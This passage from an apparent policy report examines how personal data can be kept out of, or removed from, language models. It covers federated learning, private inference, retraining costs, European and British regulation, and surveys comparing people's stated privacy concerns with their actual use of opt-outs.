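A provider could save computing power by using private training only when it fine-tunes on users' conversations. Ramesh and colleagues tried this on GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. On the AI articles, 37.7% of the model's claims were supported after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% after private fine-tuning at ε = 16, and 31.6% at ε = 8. It scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 produced no measurable gain, though the model kept its existing knowledge. Private fine-tuning could protect Ana's health conversation but not her forum post, which was in the pretraining data.

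### Federated learning

In federated learning, the training data stays on people's devices. Google introduced the method in 2016 and has used it to improve word predictions on phone keyboards.

1. A server sends the current model to a group of devices.
2. Each device trains its copy briefly on the data stored there.
3. The device sends back the change in the parameters, called an update.
4. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the shared model and starts another round.

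An update can still reveal what someone typed. A language model contains a table with a row of numbers for every token, and training on Ana's messages mainly changes the rows for the tokens in those messages. Anyone who sees her update on its own may be able to tell that she typed the name of an illness. In some experiments, researchers have reconstructed whole passages or images from updates.

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. Suppose Ana's update to one parameter is 5 and her brother's is 3. Their phones agree on a random number, 17. Ana's phone adds it to her update and sends 22, and her brother's phone subtracts it from his and sends −14. The server can add these to get the total, 8, but can't work out who contributed what. This works only if enough of the other participants are genuine, because an operator that controlled all the other phones could subtract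 their updates from the total and recover Ana's.

A model trained with federated learning can also memorise what participants typed, so developers may combine the method with differential privacy. Federated learning suits guarantees that cover all of one person's data, because each phone can clip its whole update before sending it.

If Ana leaves, her phone stops contributing, but her earlier updates have already changed the shared model, and everyone else's later updates built on the result. With secure aggregation, the server never saw her individual updates, so it cannot subtract them. Removing her influence exactly would require going back to the model from before she joined and repeating every later round without her, but some of the phones may be gone and others may have deleted their data. Otherwise, Ana has to rely on differential privacy, if the developer used it, to limit how much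 her data could have affected the model.

Each round also takes time and bandwidth. A model with a billion parameters, at two bytes each, requires a 2-gigabyte download and a 2-gigabyte upload unless the developer compresses it. Phones cannot train the largest language models. Federated learning also does not help with Ana's advert, since she published it on the open web.

### Asking a question without handing it over

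When Ana asks a chatbot about her diagnosis, the model needs her question in readable form. She can run the model herself, use a server designed to hide the question from its operator, or rely on the provider's promise not to store it.

To run a model on her own device, Ana needs enough memory to hold its parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, 8 billion parameters need 4 gigabytes and 70 billion need 35, so the largest models do not fit on a phone or an ordinary laptop. She has to trust the app not to upload her messages, but she can check that it still works with the network switched off. If the app searches the web for her, the search engine receives the query.

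Confidential cloud processing runs the model inside a chip's trusted execution environment, which the operator can't see into. Ana's device first checks the chip's signed report against the published fingerprint of an approved program, then encrypts her question so that only that program can read it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, uses this kind of check and lets outside researchers inspect the software. Ana doesn't have to trust the operator's staff, but she still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever examined the program, because an approved program could expose her question by writing it to a log.

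Under a zero-retention contract, the provider processes the question as usual but promises not to store it after answering. No technical barrier stops the provider from breaking the promise, and Ana cannot see whether a crash report kept a copy. The contract can still matter in court, since the 2025 order to preserve ChatGPT users' deleted chats did not cover customers who had one. Providers mainly offer these contracts to businesses, so Ana's clinic is more likely to get one than she is.

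| Arrangement | Whom or what Ana must trust | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Model on her own device | The app, and the security of the device | Her own hardware, and usually a less capable model |
| Confidential cloud processing | The chip's manufacturer, and the approved program | Specialised chips, some speed, and harder fault-finding for the provider |
| Zero-retention contract | The provider's staff, systems and word | Little computing, but no saved history and often a business account |

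Ana can also remove personal details before she sends a question to an ordinary chatbot, and OpenAI's filter for this is small enough to run in a web browser. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) tests small models that replace each detail on the user's device with an invented one of the same type. The models can replace only what the detector finds, and OpenAI's filter found 63% of the details in the study's check on 100 sample texts. Ana could swap her name, town and clinic for false ones, but she cannot take the diagnosis out of a question about the diagnosis. The method works better when the names don't affect the answer, such as when she wants a tenancy agreement summarised.

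## What counts as feasible

When a company says it can't remove a person's phone number from a model, it may mean that nobody knows how, that the work would cost too much, that no outsider could confirm the result, or that no law requires the company to try. People use "feasible" in all four senses, so a claim that removal is feasible in one sense can obscure that it isn't in another.

A result is possible in principle if a known procedure produces it, and affordable if the organisation can pay for it without giving up the service or much of its quality. It is checkable if someone other than the developer can confirm it, and required by law if a regulator or court can compel it. The law can require results that nobody outside the developer can check, and it does not require some that would be easy to achieve, such as training chatbots on ordinary chats only if the user opts in.

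| Mechanism | Possible in principle | Affordable | Checkable by outsiders | Required by European law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping data out of future training | Yes, if the filter recognises it | Yes | No, users can't see the filter | Yes, after a valid objection or withdrawal |
| Deleting stored records | Yes | Usually, with a brief slowdown of the database | Only by inspection | Yes, with exceptions |
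| Retraining from scratch | Yes, exactly | For small models | With a log or proof, not from answers | Only if the model contains the data and the cost is proportionate |
| Sharded or modular training | Yes, exactly | For few requests, often with worse models | With a log or proof | No rule names it |
| Certified removal | For linear models, not yet for chatbots | Yes, where it works | Through the procedure only | No rule names it |
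| Unlearning in a language model | Unproven, and content often returns | Yes | Poorly, since tests are easy to pass | No rule names it |
| Output filter | Yes, but the data stays in the model | Yes | Partly, by asking the chatbot | Regulators differ on whether it is enough |
| Differentially private training | Yes, up to a bound | With a much less capable model | Weakly, by audit | No, but it helps to show a model is anonymous |
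| Running a model on one's own device | Yes | For smaller models | Yes, by switching off the network | No |
| Paying contributors by influence | Approximately | For small models | No, and scores can be manipulated | No |

European law most clearly requires the company to keep Ana's data out of future training and to delete its records. The company can afford to do both, but Ana can't confirm that it has done either. She could much more easily check a model that ran on her own laptop, but no law entitles her to one.

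### The price of retraining on request

Suppose a training run costs C, the developer repeats it f times a year to leave out everyone who has asked, and N people ask each year. Then

cost per request = f × C ÷ N

If a training run costs $100 million and a developer retrains four times a year to remove the data of 100,000 people, it spends $400 million a year, or $4,000 per request. Retraining every three months would fit the GDPR's three-month maximum for telling people what the company has done about their requests, although the removal itself may take longer than the reply.

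| Cost of a run | Runs a year | Requests a year | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 4 | 100,000 | $4,000 |
| $100 million | 12 | 100,000 | $12,000 |
| $100 million | 4 | 1,000 | $400,000 |
| $100 million | 4 | 10 million | $40 |
| $1 billion | 4 | 100,000 | $40,000 |
| $1 million (fine-tuning only) | 12 | 100,000 | $120 |

Quarterly retraining costs the developer $400 million a year whether ten people make requests or ten million, so the number of requests changes only the average cost per request. Within each quarterly batch, the first request costs $100 million and the rest add almost nothing. A regulator who considers Ana's request alone will therefore always find retraining disproportionate, while one who considers a whole quarter's requests together might not.

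Published estimates of C vary widely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. The Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost $5.6 million in rented computing. Using that figure for C would reduce the $4,000 to $224.

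DeepSeek's figure is a fair guide to the cost of repeating the training run, though a poor estimate of what the model cost to develop, because it leaves out research, staff and failed experiments. A developer that retrains already knows how to build the model, but it would still have to redo the fine-tuning and safety tests and replace any smaller models it had trained on the old model's answers.

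### Waiting for the next planned model

Developers replace their models anyway. If a company already plans one new pretraining run a year, only three of the four runs above are extra, and the cost per request falls to $3,000. If it makes no extra runs and instead excludes the requesters' data from the next planned run, it pays only for handling the requests and filtering the data.

Pattern matching took 0.2 milliseconds per document in the test described earlier, so filtering 10 billion documents would take about 560 processor-hours, which cost less than $100 to rent. Staff time costs more. If an employee paid $40 an hour spends 15 minutes on each request, checking who is asking and whether the matches are theirs, the cost is $10 per request, or $1 million for all 100,000, which is one four-hundredth of the cost of quarterly retraining.

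People who ask a company to remove their data have to wait for its next model. Suppose the company freezes its training snapshot once a year and releases the model three months later. Someone who asks the day after the freeze waits 15 months for a model without their data, and the average wait is nine months. Until then, the company can only suppress the data in the old model's answers.

The wait can be longer than release dates suggest, because many new versions are the same pretrained model with further fine-tuning, which does not remove Ana's forum post. The gaps between generations of Meta's Llama models are a better guide. Meta released new generations in July 2023, April 2024 and April 2025, nine to twelve months apart. Customers may also stay on an old version for months after its replacement appears.

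According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, France's regulator, the CNIL, lets developers retrain periodically to limit costs and serve many requests at once. They must then give users the updated model, and may require its use by contract. The CNIL's earlier draft, *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), also recommended a reasonable gap between assembling a dataset and training on it, so that people can object first. The gap delays training and makes the data slightly older. It would help Ana only if she knew that the developer had her advert.

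### Models that anyone can download

None of this works for a model whose parameters, or weights, the developer has published. Meta said in March 2025 that its Llama models had been downloaded a billion times. That count includes repeat downloads, but nobody knows who holds the copies. Users have also compressed, fine-tuned and merged published models and then shared the results under new names.

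If the developer retrains without Ana's post and publishes the new version, the old one still works on every computer that has it. The developer can ask hosting sites to remove the old files and downloaders to delete theirs. If 99% of 100,000 downloaders comply, 1,000 copies remain, and any one of them is enough to recover her number. Output filters don't help for these copies either.

Article 19 of the GDPR requires a controller to tell each recipient of the data about an erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A developer that licensed its weights to 50 companies can write to all 50 and enforce the contract, but one that let strangers download them doesn't know whom to notify. The exception therefore applies where Ana has lost the most control. For shared datasets, the CNIL recommends access through an interface or at least a log of downloads, and a developer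 could keep a similar log for weights. But the log would not help Ana much, because some downloaders will be outside Europe and the GDPR does not apply to a person who runs the model purely for private purposes.

Developers of open models therefore have to filter the data, test for memorised personal details and allow time for objections before release. Differential privacy suits them especially well because its bound on privacy loss still holds after other people modify the model. Google released VaultGemma's weights on that basis, though few people would choose it over a more capable model.

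### How the law counts cost

Article 17(1) of the GDPR, which obliges a controller to erase personal data, has no exception for cost. Article 17(2) does take account of "available technology and the cost of implementation", but only to limit the effort a controller must make to tell others about an erasure. Article 25, on data protection by design, also lets controllers consider the state of the art and the cost when they choose safeguards. A company that wants to refuse erasure because retraining a model is too expensive therefore needs another legal ground.

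The CNIL, France's data protection regulator, judges feasibility by balancing a person's rights against a company's freedom to conduct a business. It published its guidance on rights in February 2025 (CNIL, *AI and GDPR*, 2025). The current text, *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), treats large language models trained on public sources as generally containing personal data, so the rights apply to the model as well as to the dataset. The CNIL then considers whether the response a person wants is proportionate. It weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm its disclosure would do, for example when a model wrongly attributes a crime to someone, against the computing, money and staff the remedy would require and its environmental impact, especially if it involves retraining.

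The CNIL calls retraining "particularly expensive and delicate" and filters imperfect. It adds that its view of what developers can do applies only to the current state of the art. A refusal lawful this year could become unlawful once someone invents a cheaper method.

This balancing fits some requests better than others. If Ana objects to processing based on a developer's legitimate interests, Article 21 lets the developer continue if it has compelling grounds, and the cost of a $100 million training run might qualify. If she withdraws consent for the use of her health conversation, or the company never had a lawful basis, the text of Article 17 contains no such test. The conversation also scores higher on the CNIL's scale than her phone number, because it is more sensitive and because a provider that used it only for fine-tuning can repeat that stage cheaply. Her phone number is in the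 pretraining data, so the CNIL's test would probably leave her with a filter until the next model.

The CNIL suggests that a developer may ask a person to supply the prompts that show the model has memorised their data. Ana would then have to paste in the start of her advert and see whether the chatbot finishes it. A failure wouldn't prove much, since a memorised number may appear only once in many attempts. A developer that cannot identify people also doesn't have to keep its training data just to answer requests. If it discards the dataset, it can no longer retrain the model on the same data with hers removed.

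Regulators have also proposed relaxing a ban because developers can't reliably obey it. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, an October 2026 comparison of British and European expectations, describes draft EDPB guidelines on web scraping. None of the exceptions to the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data fits model training neatly. Under the draft, sensitive data that a crawler picks up incidentally may escape the strict prohibition, case by case, if four conditions hold:

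- the processing resembles a search engine's;
- the developer did not set out to collect such data;
- it was genuinely difficult to tell beforehand that the crawl would catch it;
- the developer takes measures to stop it spreading.

### The British statement of October 2026

Britain kept the GDPR's rules in its own law after leaving the EU, and its regulator, the ICO, has been more openly uncertain about how they apply. In 2024 it asked for views on how people could exercise their rights over generative models. Developers and industry bodies said that retraining a model to erase someone's influence was impractical or not technically feasible, and wanted to use output filters instead. Civil society groups said that a model is unlawful if its developer can't honour people's rights, and that it must be retrained on compliant data.

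In its response that December, *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, the ICO sided with neither. It said the industry had given it no clear and verifiable evidence about practical measures. It said filters might not be sufficient, because they "do not actually remove the data from the model", and that without effective tools a developer's processing might be unlawful. The CNIL has been more receptive to filters. Its July 2025 recommendations present robust filters around a model as one way to avoid processing personal data at all.

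According to Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, the ICO chose 11 developers for a supervision programme it set up in 2025, based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data. It paused its work on xAI after opening a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot. On 8 October 2026 it announced that the other ten had made or promised changes: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek and Stability AI.

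DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) reports that the changes include clearer information, stronger ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher assessments of safeguards, and that the regulator is monitoring whether the companies deliver. The published examples are mostly paperwork. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* describes Anthropic explaining its purposes more fully in its privacy policy for non-users, and Apple promising to document its exclusion filters and its reasons for relying on legitimate interests. Such documents would help Ana work out whom to ask, but they don't commit either company to removing anything from a model.

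In the same statement, the ICO concedes that current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance with UK data protection law, and it is raising "these boundaries of the law" with the government. In 2024 it had warned developers that they might be breaking the law. It has not said whether it wants the duties relaxed, clarified or backed by new powers. The government was already asking for evidence on data regulation and AI, and the campaign group Privacy International replied in September with *PI’s response to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*.

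The ICO has not given developers a general exemption in the meantime. They must still identify a lawful basis, be transparent, let people exercise their rights and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). The regulator promises to be "pragmatic, evidence-based and proportionate", and to intervene where organisations cause avoidable harm, though much will depend on what it considers avoidable.

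### Relaxing the duty or withdrawing the model

Ana's phone number is an easy case for relaxing a duty that costs too much to meet. Spending $100 million to remove the number from a model would protect her slightly better than a good filter, but the same money could pay for better filters, faster handling of requests and checks on the next dataset. Withdrawing the model would harm everyone who uses it.

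Supporters of a person who asks for her data to be removed can reply that the developer created the expense by choosing to train one indivisible model on data about people it had never asked. If that expense excuses the developer, the company whose system makes data hardest to remove has the lightest duty, while a competitor that paid for separable training has to honour every request. We would not accept this reasoning from a factory owner who said the toxic waste was mixed in too thoroughly to remove.

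The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has acted on a similar view, repeatedly ordering companies to destroy what they built from improperly obtained data.

| Company and year | Data | What it had to destroy besides the data |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook profiles collected by deception | Algorithms and equations derived from them |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Photos that users stored in an app | Face recognition models and algorithms |
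| WW (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | Children's details collected without proper parental consent | Algorithms derived from them |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Images of shoppers | Face recognition models and algorithms derived from them |
| Avast, 2024 | Web browsing records | Products and algorithms derived from them |

Everalbum's case is the closest to Ana's. The FTC alleged that the company had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts and then kept them. The company had also trained face recognition on users' photos. The FTC ordered it to delete both the photos and the models trained on them.

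These orders show that destroying a model is a practical remedy, but they don't show that a regulator would use it on a major chatbot. Most were settlements, so no court tested the remedy. The models were narrow, and the FTC was punishing deception or unlawful collection, not an honest failure to remove one person's data from a lawfully trained model. In Europe, under the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models, authorities can still order the erasure of a whole model that was trained unlawfully, but only if the order is proportionate, which is hardest to establish for the most widely used models.

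In 2025, Anthropic settled a large copyright case by agreeing to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement required it to destroy the downloaded files but not any models.

Applied strictly, the reply that a model "should not have been trained" would forbid nearly every current chatbot, including those built by companies that filtered carefully, because any large web crawl contains personal data that filters miss, and no known design combines exact removal with the quality of the best models. Some supporters of the rule would accept that ban. A regulator that would not could still measure cost as of the time the developer designed the system, and refuse to count expenses that inexpensive planning would have avoided.

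Under that rule, a provider that had thrown away the pretrained model it had fine-tuned could not use the resulting cost of removing Ana's health conversation as an excuse. A copy of a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter and costs roughly $50 a month to store. The provider would have a better excuse for not removing her forum post, provided it had screened the crawl for phone numbers and kept a record of its sources.

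## The gap between stated importance and practice

In surveys, most people object to AI companies training on their data, but far fewer send a company a formal request to remove it. A developer can resist an expensive duty to remove data by pointing out that hardly anyone asks. No large developer appears to offer to remove an individual's data from a trained model.

### What people tell surveys

The privacy group noyb, which considers Meta's opt-out arrangement for training on public posts unlawful, commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training (noyb, 2025), while 66% said they did not (MLex, *Meta's AI training opposed by two-thirds of German users, Noyb survey says*, 2025).

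noyb had an obvious interest in the result, but the question concerned a real plan for the respondents' own data. Most surveys ask about broader worries. S&P Global (2026) used a sample representative of the US population. Usercentrics, a company that sells consent software, has surveyed consumers twice, as PPC Land and Decision Marketing's *Brits demanding greater data transparency in AI age* report. PPC Land also covers a survey by a company called Shift.

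| Survey | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup for noyb, 2025 | 1,000 Meta users in Germany | They want Meta to train on their data | 7% |
| Usercentrics, 2025 (PPC Land) | Consumers | They are uncomfortable with AI training on their data | 59% |
| Usercentrics, 2026 (Decision Marketing) | UK consumers | They are uncomfortable with AI training on their data | 61% |
| Shift, 2026 (PPC Land) | 1,448 Americans | Privacy is a top concern about AI | 48% |
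| S&P Global, 2026 | US consumers | Risks to their data privacy worry them about the future of generative AI | 51.3% |
| S&P Global, 2026 | US consumers | New experiences that require sharing personal data concern them | 77.6% |

Privacy ranked first among more than a dozen possible concerns in the S&P Global survey, ahead of fraud and job losses. Yet 54% of the same sample had used generative AI tools, a third of them daily. Telling a pollster about a concern requires no sacrifice, so the surveys are much better evidence of people's preferences than of what they would give up to satisfy them.

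### What people do

People say they do a good deal to protect their data. In Cloaked's *How Americans Feel About Sharing Their Data With AI* (2026), a survey of 1,009 US adults, more than half said they had opted out of data collection, tracking or targeted advertising, and nearly a third said they had given an AI platform a false name or birthday. Usercentrics found that 88% of UK consumers had taken some step to protect their data in the previous six months, though a "step" could be as small as rejecting cookies on a website. Cloaked sells privacy tools, so it benefits from such findings too.

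Companies' own records are firmer evidence. California requires businesses that handle data on very large numbers of people to publish how many privacy requests they receive. The table uses the latest counts from Google's *California Privacy Rights Report*, SpaceXSI (the company behind the Grok chatbot), Wells Fargo's *California Consumer Privacy Act record-keeping disclosure* and Paramount's *CCPA Metrics 2025*. Wells Fargo and Paramount serve as a comparison for the AI companies.

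| Company, 2025 | Deletion requests sent to the company | What people did in larger numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 16 | About 60.9 million deletions with the My Activity tool |
| SpaceXSI | 65 | 229,589 downloads of their own data through a setting |
| Wells Fargo | 326 | 435,500 opt-outs from the sale or sharing of data |
| Paramount | 479 | 9,456 opt-outs |

The two columns cover different populations. Google's 16 requests came from Californians, while its 60.9 million deletions came from users across the United States. Californians are about 12% of Americans, so a proportionate share would be some 7 million deletions, still more than 400,000 for every request. The tool covers searches and other activity as well as AI, and one person can use it many times. Even so, the 16 requests greatly understate demand for deletion, presumably because most people who wanted something deleted used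 the tool and had no reason to write.

OpenAI received 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024 through its privacy portal, ChatGPT and email combined, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026). ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users at the end of that year, or roughly 400 for every request. Meta received 1,193 deletion requests in 2023 through its support channels for Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and its other products.

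None of these AI companies' counts includes the people who turned off training. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, gives one indication of how common this is. Among participants asked about the training opt-out, 14% said they had used it in such conversations. One might expect a higher figure, since these are some of the most private things people type.

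### Whether low use means that people do not care

The usual inference that people who don't use a control are content with the company's practices is valid only if they know about the control, can use it without much trouble, lose nothing by using it and would notice the harm it prevents.

Many people do not know how to opt out. In the German survey, only 40% of Instagram users remembered Meta's in-app notice and 39% of Facebook users remembered its email, according to Decision Marketing's *Only 7% of Meta users agree with AI data grab policy*. Meta had said that these messages would contain the opt-out link. Suppose the people who remembered the notice were as likely as everyone else to oppose the training, and every opponent among them used the link. Then 40% of 66%, or about 26% of users, would have opted out, which would make opposition look like a minority concern even though two thirds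 of users objected. Only 21% of those aged 16 to 30 remembered hearing from Meta, so under the same assumptions their opt-out rate would have been at most about 14%.

In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), researchers watched ten people complete tasks with a chatbot that had its training and memory settings in the same place as ChatGPT's. Nobody looked for the settings. When the researchers added a panel that displayed them, eight people explored them and five used at least one. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), which also tested a privacy panel, one participant said the panel had "opened my eyes to how much data I was feeding the chatbots".

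Effort also matters, and the Irish regulator's recent caseload is an unplanned test of its effect, because people now use chatbots to draft their complaints. The Data Protection Commission received 16,160 new cases in 2025, up from 11,091 the year before, and attributes much of the rise to AI in its annual report, according to the law firm Maples Group. About 17% of complaints concerned erasure. In early 2026, contacts were 60% above their 2024 level, and other European authorities have seen the same trend (Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026)). Some of these people may have had new grievances, and chatbots may also encourage weak complaints. But if much of the increase comes from easier drafting, many people previously had complaints they didn't file because writing one was too much work.

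California is trying to make opting out easier. From January 2027, it will require web browsers to offer an opt-out signal like the Global Privacy Control, a change CalPrivacy supported. However, the signal will not turn off training in a chatbot.

Opting out has also had drawbacks. Until April 2024, ChatGPT users who refused training lost their chat history, because OpenAI put both under one control (*Position* (2025)). Google's Keep activity setting still controls both. Users quoted in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) complained of faults after they opted out, and of a ChatGPT setting that OpenAI had renamed while the guides still used the old name. Defaults further weaken any inference from users' settings to their preferences. Leaving training on does not prove that users favor it, just as leaving it off would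 not prove that they opposed it if OpenAI had made that the default.

The harm is also hard to see. If a provider trains on Ana's health conversation, nothing in her account changes. If a stranger gets her phone number from a chatbot and calls her, she will not know where he found it. Someone who understands the controls may also have a reason to ignore them, since the Hamburg data protection authority (2025) told Meta's users that objecting would not reverse training already done. Cloaked describes its respondents as resigned, because avoiding these apps no longer seems realistic to them.

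Indifference still explains part of the gap. Three of the eight people who explored the settings in the panel experiment used neither setting, even with researchers watching. The emotional support study also found that people were less willing to use a chatbot with a training opt-out than one with a deletion control. Some did not understand the opt-out, and others felt betrayed by what it implied. On this evidence, a large share of people would press a button to keep their data out of training, but few would write a letter or give up the service.

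### What organisations say and do

Organisations show a similar gap, even though they have staff responsible for closing it. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed people responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. In almost every category of AI risk, more organisations considered the risk relevant than were actively working to reduce it. The difference was especially large for personal privacy and intellectual property infringement.

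Nearly 60% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as the main obstacle to responsible AI practices, up from about 50% a year earlier. The average score on McKinsey's four-level scale was 2.3. Organisations that had made somebody clearly accountable averaged 2.6, and those that had not averaged 1.8. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses the same survey, describes level 2 organisations as still introducing their practices and level 3 organisations as having all the necessary ones in place. Better-run organisations may be more likely to appoint someone, so the scores do not prove that the appointment made the difference.

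The survey covers many industries but excludes China. Most organisations like those surveyed use AI systems that others have trained, so the survey is better evidence of how a bank or hospital protects customers' records than of whether an AI developer can remove a person's data from a model.

Some apparent gaps in surveys arise because the questions are about different things. In a KPMG survey reported by Cybersecurity Dive, 91% of business leaders called data security, privacy and risk concerns the top factor influencing their AI plans, while 43% were building security controls into their AI agents. The first question combines three concerns and the second covers one kind of safeguard for one kind of product, so the difference between the two percentages does not measure a gap between stated importance and practice.

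Denmark's data protection authority has received many reports of employees pasting or uploading citizens' personal data into public AI tools (Datatilsynet's *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026)). Most of the organisations involved had internal rules against this and had tried to make staff aware of them. The authority concluded that rules alone are often not enough. It wants organisations that handle a lot of personal data to add technical barriers where possible, and to check whether they work, for instance by logging employees' use of AI and examining samples.

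In Britain, the ICO audited companies that supply software to schools. Many used children's information for their own purposes, including training AI features, often without adequate records, a proper legal basis or a clear explanation to parents and pupils. The companies accepted 98% of the ICO's 596 recommendations, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Data Protection Update* (2026). Such a high rate suggests that few of the changes were technically infeasible, although accepting a recommendation is easier than carrying it out.

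Compliance staff may want stricter rules than their employers need. The Compliance Institute, an Irish professional body, surveyed 114 senior compliance professionals in financial services, and 64% opposed the EU proposal to let organisations develop and run AI on personal data without first obtaining consent (Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*).

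### What developers do about trained models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer some combination of excluding data from later training, deleting stored records and suppressing outputs. None of them promises to remove a person's data from a model that has already been trained.

OpenAI completed 98% of its 2024 deletion requests in whole or in part, and took less than 72 hours on average to respond. Retraining a large model takes far longer, so these completed requests must concern stored records. A user who receives a confirmation could easily believe that it covers the model too.

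The Hamburg authority said in its 2025 statement on Meta that training data is irrevocably part of a model and that current technology cannot remove its influence. A year earlier, it had argued that language models contain no personal data. The two positions are compatible, because a post can affect a model's parameters without being recoverable from them. But neither helps Ana, who has no right to erasure from the model under the 2024 position and no method for it under the 2025 one. The 2025 statement is also too strong as a general rule, since a developer can pay to retrain the model without her post.

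Little is public about how engineers carry out even ordinary deletion. Sun and colleagues note that Google, Microsoft and Wikipedia have published figures on the erasure requests they receive and how they respond, but little about the systems they use to process them. Google and Microsoft still decide requests largely by hand, which takes about six days on average. Researchers who study how people use the right to erasure mostly do not examine companies' internal systems.

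The best inside account comes from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, whose *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes its supervision of about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. Supervision is voluntary and separate from formal investigations. A company brings its plans and risk assessments to the commission before launch, and the commission tries to change the product while changes are still easy to make. Most of these engagements ended in recommendations. In an entry for an international award, the Data Protection Commission (2025) counted 97 recommendations for changes before processing began, to companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple.

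Transparency was a problem in 72% of decisions by the supervision function of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026). The commission criticised notices that are hard to find, do not address users or describe features people do not use. Companies sometimes had a reason for saying little, for example when explaining a fraud detection system would help fraudsters avoid it. But the commission insists that telling people afterwards does not excuse failing to tell them beforehand. These findings support the users' side, because people can hardly be blamed for ignoring a control that a company has explained badly.

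The report has a separate chapter on the right to object, but none on erasure. The improvements the commission highlights concern the legal basis for training, transparency, collecting less data and protecting children, all of which affect what goes into a model. The commission's dealings with LinkedIn, which began training on European members' data in November 2025, show how the right to object works in practice. LinkedIn reduced the data it would use, excluded users under 18, added filters for sensitive information and gave members an opt-out, which they had to find in their account settings. The commission asked for a report within five months on how well the measures worked (Open Legal Blog Archive (2025)).

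### Why so little has been built

Developers attribute their inaction to cost, the loss of useful data, unclear law, the lack of any way to check results, and weak demand. Each explanation fits some missing controls much better than others.

| Missing control | What a developer would need | Most likely reason it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training on personal chats only after opt-in | A different default, which OpenAI already uses for business customers | Loss of data |
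| An opt-out that also covers stored chats | A filter that reads the current setting, as Anthropic promises | Loss of data |
| A dated history of each user's training setting | A small log | Little demand |
| A published count of training opt-outs | One database query | No law requires it |
| Fine-tuning again without withdrawn chats | A saved pretrained model and a modest training run | Some cost, and no outsider could tell |
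| Removing one person from a large pretrained model | Full retraining, or a method that nobody has | Cost and missing science |
| Proof of removal that a user can check | Proofs or trusted hardware for very large training runs | Missing science |

Cost cannot explain the first four rows. The loss of data explains the first two much better, and the German survey indicates how large that loss might be. Under an opt-out, if everyone who saw the notice and objected had used the link, Meta would have kept about 74% of users' data. Under an opt-in, if only the 7% who approved had agreed, it would have had less than a tenth as much. More people might agree if companies asked well. Adelina Peltea of Usercentrics claims that companies which "get consent right" achieve higher opt-in rates (Advanced Television (2026)), but Usercentrics sells consent software.

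Developers are partly responsible for the weak demand for data controls. When a company leaves training on by default and hides the opt-out, the number of people who opt out reflects that design as much as what users want. Developers may also have a commercial reason to hide the opt-out. If seeing it makes people less willing to confide in a chatbot, a developer that advertised it would lose users to one that didn't. Usercentrics found that 80% of UK consumers said they would leave a service that misused their data, but nearly everyone in Cloaked's survey kept using the same apps, and companies have more reason to believe the second finding.

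Uncertainty over the legal basis for training has directly contributed to European companies' decisions to train models outside the EU, according to EAIF (2026), an industry body. That uncertainty is a less convincing excuse for leaving out simple controls, because no reading of the GDPR forbids a company to ask users first. The recent case of private messages suggests that companies respond quickly to clear rules, since they dropped plans to train on the messages within weeks of an objection from Ireland's Data Protection Commission. They gave up data they wanted, but needed no new technology to do so. When the regulator announced their commitments, it reminded users of their right to opt out of other training and encouraged them to read the companies' policies, so training remains the default and users still have to opt out themselves.

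Users' inability to check whether a provider has removed their data matters most for fine-tuning. If one provider repeated fine-tuning without a user's health conversation, and a competitor spent less by only adding a filter, the user could not tell which had done more. Until auditors demand training logs or proofs, providers get no credit for the better method and have little reason to pay for it.

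Ana's forum post is a different case, because neither a new default nor a clearer law would supply the missing method for removing it from a trained model. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, reports that the theoretical limits of unlearning are still largely unknown. A developer therefore has a reasonable excuse today for declining to remove her post from a finished model, but not for training on her chats without asking her first.
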